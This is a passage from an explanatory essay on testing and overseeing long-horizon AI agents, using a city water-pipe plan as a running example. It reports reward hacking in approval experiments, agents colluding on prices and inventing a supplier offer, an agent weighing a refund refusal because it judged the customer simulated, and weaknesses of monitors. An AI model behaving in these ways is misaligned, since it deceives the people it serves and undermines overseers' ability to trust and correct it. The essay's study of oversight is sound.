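They also tested imperfect approval on the grid by adding random errors. An agent that looked only one step ahead then failed more often. When it looked several steps ahead, it regained its performance without cheating, even when the errors were large, but when it looked too far ahead, it cheated again. A developer would have to find how many steps are enough but not too many, which is harder when the developer cannot detect the cheating.

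Because of this drawback, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating, and proposed the method for later systems whose plans people might not understand.

### Hindsight or foresight

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with RLHS. In a variant of the loan experiment, they had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, and the copy responded to the signal. Looking only one step ahead did not help, because the approval now depended on the outcome.

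They therefore recommend that approval depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer. In the safest version, the overseer judges whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. In a less restrictive version, they judge how useful the action seems, given that the agent will carry on. An overseer could also hire researchers or open a prediction market, where people bet on the result. But traders who noticed the hidden nationality signal might correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the cheating without knowing why the forecast was high. They rank simulated outcomes lower, and real outcomes last.

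Liang and colleagues' experiments show the weakness of this advice, since an agent can also make a plan look better by misleading the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent this, because misleading the overseer takes only one step. They would use other methods to counter it, such as giving overseers more help with checking answers.

Which method is safer depends on what the agent can manipulate more easily. Simulated hindsight seems better for a single piece of advice whose result a simulator can predict reasonably well. Foresight seems better for an agent that takes many actions and could interfere with how people measure the result. But it requires somebody who can predict the consequences to some degree, and there is some evidence on how well people can do this.

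### How well experts see 25 years ahead

Few people have made precise forecasts decades ahead and then had them scored. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old forecasts are often too vague to judge, and that an agency may have stopped measuring the quantity in question. Some forecasts are clear enough to score. For example, one from 1980 predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, and the real figure was about 6.1 billion.

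*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored a rare set of forecasts up to 25 years after people made them. In 1988 and 1997, a total of 47 forecasters estimated the probability that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change. Forecasters counted as experts if they had worked or published on the subject.

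They scored each forecast with the Brier score:

(f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. These are the averages over all three periods:

| | Experts | Other forecasters | Always giving the overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
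| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

The last column is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known in advance how often these events would happen. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was less than half the error in that column. When they put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, expertise made no clear difference.

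Forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they were made. For each extra year, the average score worsened by about 0.002 on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders, so 25-year forecasts scored about 0.04 and 0.10 worse than 5-year forecasts. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years. An overseer judging an agent's long-term plans could likewise average the judgments of a panel.

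Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about their result. They chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance of success, and only three countries in the study became declared nuclear powers. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the scale had steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of the answers were zero. Still, the result is evidence against the view that all forecasting at this range is hopeless.

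Picking judges by their record can mislead when the event is a rare disaster, because a judge who dismisses the disaster will usually look more accurate than a cautious one until it happens. In 1997 the study's nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No attack came, so the experts scored better. If one had, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, where lower is better.

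Also, these forecasters estimated whether something would happen, whereas MONA needs an overseer to estimate what difference one action would make. The overseer can never see what would have happened otherwise.

### Whether AI models can judge research plans

If people lack the time or knowledge to judge an agent's plans, a developer might ask another AI model to judge them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research, whose value may not be clear for years. An AI model wrote the proposals. Groups of four experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other.

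Models then had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to chance, although both were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

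These scores are imprecise because there are only 92 pairs. Someone guessing at random would typically score about 5 percentage points above or below 50%. If 20 models guessed independently, the best of them would have about an even chance of reaching 60%. So it is not clear that any of the models can do this task. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

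The human figure of 77% applies to pairs chosen partly because the preferences were strong. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. More importantly, the right answers in TASTE are experts' opinions, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have produced better research, so a model with better foresight than the experts could score badly.

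In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the judgement of six models by giving them the research literature as it stood in 2025, asking them to propose research, and comparing more than 90,000 proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on specific approaches. The comparison measures agreement with what scientists chose to work on, which may differ from what was most worth doing.

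Models do much better when results come back quickly. In Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), models designed experiments on eight AI research problems, saw the results and designed more, for up to 120 hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human experts to reach the same score, although the uncertainty range runs from slightly less to less than a quarter as much. The models and tasks differ from those in TASTE, so the comparison only suggests that current models are better at learning from feedback than at judging plans without it.

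### Practising on questions that already have answers

One way to improve a model's foresight is to train it on forecasts that people can already score. The developer gives the model a question from the past, together with only the information available then, and asks for a probability. The Brier score can serve as the penalty. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty for answering f is:

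p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

The expected penalty is lowest when the forecast f equals the event's probability p. For an event with a 30% chance, answering 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% and 0.30 for answering 0%. The model therefore does best by giving its honest estimate. It also cannot influence the result, because the event is over.

However, the Brier score barely penalizes a model for underestimating the risk of rare disasters. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening, a model that predicts 0.1% has an expected penalty of 0.0200, while one that predicts 2% has an expected penalty of 0.0196. Tetlock and colleagues suggest a logarithmic score for such cases. The penalty for a forecast f is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not. The expected penalties are then 0.139 and 0.098, a much larger difference.

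The harder problem is finding long-range questions. Text from up to 2026 includes reports of Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests, so asking a model trained on it to forecast them from 1997 would test its memory. A question gives practice at forecasting only if it resolves after the model's training text ends, which usually limits the horizon to a year or two. To practise 25-year forecasts on events up to 2026, a developer would need a model trained only on text from before about 2001, and much less text is available from that period.

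Even then, the same wars, recessions and inventions would affect the answers to thousands of questions about the same 25 years, much as the same weather affects a thousand forest stands planted together. Old questions also have answers only for the decisions people actually made, so they have the same gaps in coverage as old management records.

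## Testing and releasing AI agents with distant goals

Suppose a city has 1,200 kilometres of water pipe and can afford to replace 20 kilometres a year, or half the network in 30 years. It asks an AI agent to decide which sections to replace, in what order and with what kind of pipe. The agent reads repair records, soil maps and budgets, writes a 30-year plan, revises it every year, and emails contractors and council staff. A bad plan could look fine for a long time, because pipes made of the wrong material may not start to leak for 20 years.

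The methods used for forests and bridges can all help here, but most work less well because the agent can do so many different things.

### Simulating a city

Engineers could build a simulator of pipe breaks, like the models of bridge deterioration, and check it against the city's repair records. But the plan's success also depends on whether the council approves the budget, contractors turn up and residents tolerate closed streets. Nobody has a tested simulator of how these people behave, and the agent's writing directly influences them.

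Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, sort the differences between a simulated and a real setting into four kinds. For the water agent they might be:

- **Observation:** the simulator supplies correct pipe ages, but the city's old maps contain mistakes.
- **Action:** a simulated contractor follows every instruction, while a real one misreads some of them.
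- **Transition:** real pipes break faster than simulated ones after a dry summer.
- **Reward:** the simulator counts repair costs but not a school left without water.

Even small differences, such as the user's language, can affect an agent's performance. In one test that Liu and colleagues cite, GPT-5's error rate in using software tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when users wrote in Chinese instead of English. Models often interpreted such requests correctly but entered Chinese words where the software expected English ones.

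The city could avoid part of the problem by asking the agent for a fixed replacement rule, such as "replace the pipes with the highest expected repair cost per kilometre first". Engineers could read the rule and test it on pipes over a simulated century, as scientists did with the whaling rule. The rule would also stay the same when the developer updated the agent. The city would lose the agent's ability to respond to events that nobody foresaw, so a fixed rule works best for the parts of the plan that depend only on the pipes.

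### What simulated businesses measure

Researchers have tested many long-running agents on simulated businesses, where profit is a simple score. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), agents ran an online shop for 365 simulated days, with demand based on 98,843 real products. The agent pays a supplier as soon as a customer orders, but learns of refunds and bad reviews only later. Shi and colleagues tried eight AI models in two frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and memory). The best combination finished with 27.3% of the average assets of three human participants, none of whom had run an online shop before.

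*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software start-up for 500 days. The AI agent starts with $1 million and spends it on research and advertising, which may take weeks to bring in revenue. Only three of the 16 models finished any run with more than the starting $1 million. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, ended with $12.6 million. A simple rule with fixed prices and no AI ended with $15.8 million, but this comparison favours the rule, because the researchers found it by trying many versions in the same simulator.

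The results also varied widely between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Its average was about $3.8 million, but no run ended near that figure. A city will carry out its plan only once, so it needs to know how badly a run can go.

It is unclear how much these tests measure long-term planning in particular. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tried still lost money. The models may have been weak at running the business over any period, or 50 days may have been too short for revenue to arrive. Even 500 days is less than 5% of a 30-year plan. Newer models have come out since and would probably score higher.

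A total score can also leave out things a city would want to know. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), another simulated year of online selling, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of 18 models, multiplying its starting money by about 14, but ranked 16th on avoiding fraud.

The best-known test of this kind is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The current version lasts a simulated year and scores each model by its average final balance over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, far more than the best models make. Chen and colleagues criticise the original design because a language model plays the suppliers and may reward an agent for promises that a real supplier would not believe. Most of their own simulation therefore follows fixed rules, but those rules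 could also be unrealistic.

In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), one of the test's creators, describes how some agents made their money. Competing agents agreed to fix prices, and one agent invented a rival supplier's offer to get a discount, although nobody had told them to cheat. The water agent could have a similar incentive if the city judged it by the number of reported leaks, since it could lower that number by making leaks harder to report.

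### Whether the scores predict real performance

The evidence closest to the water example comes from agents that help maintain industrial equipment, such as pumps and cooling machines. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) discuss a 149-team competition that ranked agents on public tasks and then on hidden ones. They compared the two rankings using a correlation that is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if there is no relation.

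For planning tasks, the correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams, although the average score fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks. For execution tasks, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, but this figure is very uncertain, with a range from −0.64 to 0.45. The planning result is mildly encouraging for an agent that mostly writes plans. But the hidden tasks were also part of a test, so even a perfect correlation would not show how well an agent maintains a real pump.

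Tests on real work suggest that high benchmark scores can be misleading. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models scored 65% on average. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general ability. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

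Success in one real setting may not carry over to another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. The shop lost money in the first month, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost. Newer models and better oversight tools improved the results considerably. But when the same system ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

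Agents are improving quickly, though. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the office experiment led to AI-run stores and cafés within about a year. Petersson says the vending machines struggled at first and became workable after about six months. A café in Stockholm then lost 6,000 (currency not given) in a few months under one model and seemed to do better under its replacement. But the first model ran it during the unusual publicity of the café's launch, so the comparison is not fair.

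None of these cases measures how closely a model's profit in a simulated business matches its profit in a real one. Researchers could measure this for vending machines within a year or two, but they would have to wait 30 years to compare a water plan's simulated results with its real ones.

### Agents that suspect a test

A policy tested in a simulated forest receives only numbers and cannot tell whether the trees are real, but a general-purpose agent can notice that its surroundings look artificial and act differently. In one Vending-Bench run, Claude Fable considered refusing a refund for a faulty product on the grounds that a simulated customer could not be harmed. In its September 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic was cautious about results from settings that its models had described as simulated, and said that building tests that represent behaviour in real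 use is an open research problem.

Petersson's company tries to reduce the problem by copying a real business at a chosen moment, including all its messages and accounts, and simulating only what happens next. Agents then showed far fewer signs of suspecting a simulation, especially in the first few exchanges.

The city could copy its own files in the same way and see how the agent handles next year's revision. Later years would be harder to simulate convincingly. To test how the agent would act in 2050, somebody would have to invent 24 years of council minutes, prices and news, and a capable model might well detect that they were invented.

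### Old records and new versions

Testers can check the agent's forecasts against the city's repair records, which show how often pipes of each age and material have broken. For example, they can give the agent the records up to 2016 and compare its predictions with the breaks since then. This is a fairer test than asking about famous events, because the repair records were probably not in the agent's training text.

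The records are much less useful for evaluating the agent's proposals. Past managers chose between repairing a pipe and replacing it, but the agent might suggest changing the water's chemistry to slow corrosion, sharing trenches with an internet company, or paying residents to report damp patches. The records contain no examples of such actions, so evaluators have no outcomes to reweight. A forest policy that picks from 25 listed actions can also choose one that nobody has tried, but the evaluator knows the list and can arrange trials.

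Agents can misread such gaps themselves. Petersson's team asked the model running the Stockholm café to justify its opening hours. It replied that they were the best possible hours because the café had made no sales outside them, but the café had never been open outside them. Similarly, the water agent might conclude that a district's pipes are sound because nobody has recorded a leak there, when nobody has inspected them.

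Each new version of the underlying model is also a new policy. According to Epoch AI's list, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Fable 5 on 9 June. The gaps between releases were 70 and 54 days. At one version every two months, there would be 180 versions in 30 years. Even if the city changed versions only once a year, it would use 30 policies in that time and have a year of experience with each.

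A newer version is not always better at the task. Petersson reports that Opus 4.8 and Fable both did worse on Vending-Bench than Opus 4.7. The framework also affects performance, and in the online shop the eight models averaged 53% more in final assets with one framework than with the other. An evaluator therefore has to test the model and framework together, and repeat the test when either changes.

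If the developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define it), the city could keep using one version for decades, but it would miss later improvements, which may be large.

### Two months of observation

AI companies also sometimes release models in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, in a security programme called Project Glasswing. Digital Applied (2026) still listed it as restricted in mid-June, after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* calls Fable 5 the first publicly available model of the Mythos class.

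The public got a model of this class about two months after the first restricted release. That may be enough time to learn something about hacking, where an attempt succeeds or fails within hours or days, but it is less than 1% of a 30-year plan. The public model also differed from the one the selected organisations had been using, so their experience applied to it only indirectly.

The city could run its own staged rollout by letting the agent plan one district for five years. Like a forest pilot, this would expose operating faults but not late failures. By the end, the developer might have released 30 newer versions and stopped offering the one the city tested.

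### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand trials

A popular agent could soon be advising a thousand cities. Because copies of one model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, these deployments would not be a thousand independent tests.

Suppose any planner has a 10% chance of overestimating how long a new type of plastic pipe will last. If a thousand human planners, each working for a different city, judge this independently, about 100 cities will make the mistake, and the other 900 can be compared with them. If all the cities use copies of one model and the copies always agree, there is a 90% chance that no city makes the mistake and a 10% chance that all of them do. The expected number of bad plans is 100 either way, but with the copies, a thousand cities might need new pipes at the same time, with too few crews to lay them.

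If results from 1,000 cities have a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to results from only about 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2) ≈ 5 independent cities. This is the same correction as for forest plots that share a stand. A million cities would still be equivalent to about 5. The 0.2 is only an illustration, and human planners are not fully independent either, since many learn from the same textbooks and buy from the same manufacturers.

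Copies can still show how one version behaves in different conditions, such as cold climates, sandy soils or small towns, but they are much less useful for revealing a shared flaw that takes 20 years to appear.

An experiment by Petersson's team illustrates how similarly copies of an AI agent can behave. An AI-run radio station had agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches. The team copied the station and repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials, Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in none.

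Even 25 trials without a failure leave some doubt. A model that would play the song 11% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of refusing 25 times in a row (0.89^25). All 25 trials also used the same request. Testing 25 different requests would provide more evidence about a model's judgement than repeating that one another 25 times.

### Finding the choices that matter

An agent takes far more actions than people can check. Suppose the water agent takes 40,000 small actions in a yearly revision, such as opening files, running calculations and sending messages. Checking each one for a minute would take an engineer 667 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Checking a random 1% would take less than seven hours, but if five of the actions were important, the engineer would have about a 5% chance of seeing any of them.

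Asking for approval at each step doesn't solve this. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review evidence that people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also argue that people who rely on automation for a long time lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes. This is a particular worry for a 30-year plan, because by 2045 the city may have no engineer who has ever written one without the agent.

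Another AI model could instead look through the record and point out the choices that a person should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test how well models do this for software projects. It has three parts, with 100 cases each:

1. The researchers deleted some requirements from a project's description. The monitoring model had to notice what the program did that the description no longer specified.
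2. They changed a program's behaviour in five places, in ways that still passed all its existing tests. The monitor had to find the changes.
3. They took records of real people working with coding agents and cut them off just before the person objected to something. The monitor had to identify the choice that the person was about to question.

In the third part, eight models that received the raw records identified at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55% of cases. Sun and colleagues examined three of the models more closely and found that their average fell from 67% for the shortest third of the records to 42% for the longest third. Their method of organising the evidence into a graph of linked actions raised the average for the longest records to 53%.

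If a monitor had an independent 53% chance of finding each of the water agent's five important choices, it would find all five only about 4% of the time. Nobody has tested monitors on water plans, so the real figure could be higher or lower. A monitor that found two or three of the choices would still be much more useful than a random sample.

The second part of the benchmark is relevant to any agent whose work has to pass automatic checks. Suppose the water agent switches from ranking pipes by how much water they lose to ranking them by how often they break. The budget still adds up and every pipe still has a replacement date, so the checks pass. But large pipes with slow leaks move down the list, and the city may lose water for decades. Sun and colleagues scored monitors from 0 to 1 on how well they understood such changes in software. The best model scored 0.73 with the graph, and the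 worst scored 0.16.

### Setting limits in advance

If people cannot check every step, they can decide beforehand what the agent may do. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing only overall results is too coarse and often too late. They recommend that the person in charge first write down the rules, values and limits, along with the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards that person examines what the agent did and improves the instructions for the next round. The city might decide that the agent:

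- may not sign contracts
- must ask an engineer before choosing a material that the city has never used
- must report any change in how it measures leaks or costs
- may not postpone the same district more than twice without a vote of the council

The last limit guards against harm that builds up slowly. Suppose repairs in one district always cost slightly more than elsewhere, so the agent postpones them by a year at each revision. Each delay seems reasonable and the city's total costs look good, but after ten revisions the district has waited ten years. An engineer who reviewed one revision at a time could easily miss this.

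The city can enforce some limits through software, for example by giving the agent no means of signing a contract. Other limits depend on how the agent interprets them. For example, it might not count a delay as a postponement if it had also redrawn the district's boundary. Baum and colleagues discuss the danger that written limits give people an illusion of control. Limits also cover only the harms people foresaw, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list everything a flexible agent might do. The city therefore needs people who can overrule the agent in unforeseen cases, and rules about when they may do so, much as the tuna fishery has for its algorithm.

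### Checking the work step by step

A more optimistic view is that people can judge a 30-year plan without waiting 30 years, by checking each step soon after the agent takes it. MONA similarly rewards each step for how good it looks to an overseer. Cities also approve human engineers' long-term plans after checking the data, methods and costs, without requiring proof that the plans will work.

Here is how this might apply to the water plan:

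| Part of the plan | How people could check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Age and material of the pipes | Dig a few test holes | Within weeks |
| Costs | Ask contractors for quotes | Within months |
| Forecast of breaks | Compare it with actual repairs | After one to five years |
| Choice of pipe material | See how long the pipes last, with laboratory tests as an early sign | After decades |
| Order of replacement | Compare it with another order, which the city never tries | Never directly |

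The optimists have a good case for the first three rows, which probably cover most of the agent's 40,000 actions. Somebody could also have caught many of the failures described above quickly. Anyone who knew the café's history could see what was wrong with the argument about its opening hours.

But most of the plan's long-term value depends on the last two rows. Suppose the agent chooses a pipe that costs 10% less but lasts 40 years instead of 80. The plan passes every early check because the price is correct, the contractor lays the pipe properly and it doesn't leak in the first five years. But the pipe costs 80% more per year of service (0.9/40 compared with 1/80).

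Checking steps is still worthwhile, partly because it leaves only a few choices that nobody can check soon. The city's engineers could make those choices themselves and leave the rest to the agent. The engineers can't predict what will happen over 30 years either, but they could use two or three materials instead of one, so that a mistake about any of them would affect only part of the network.
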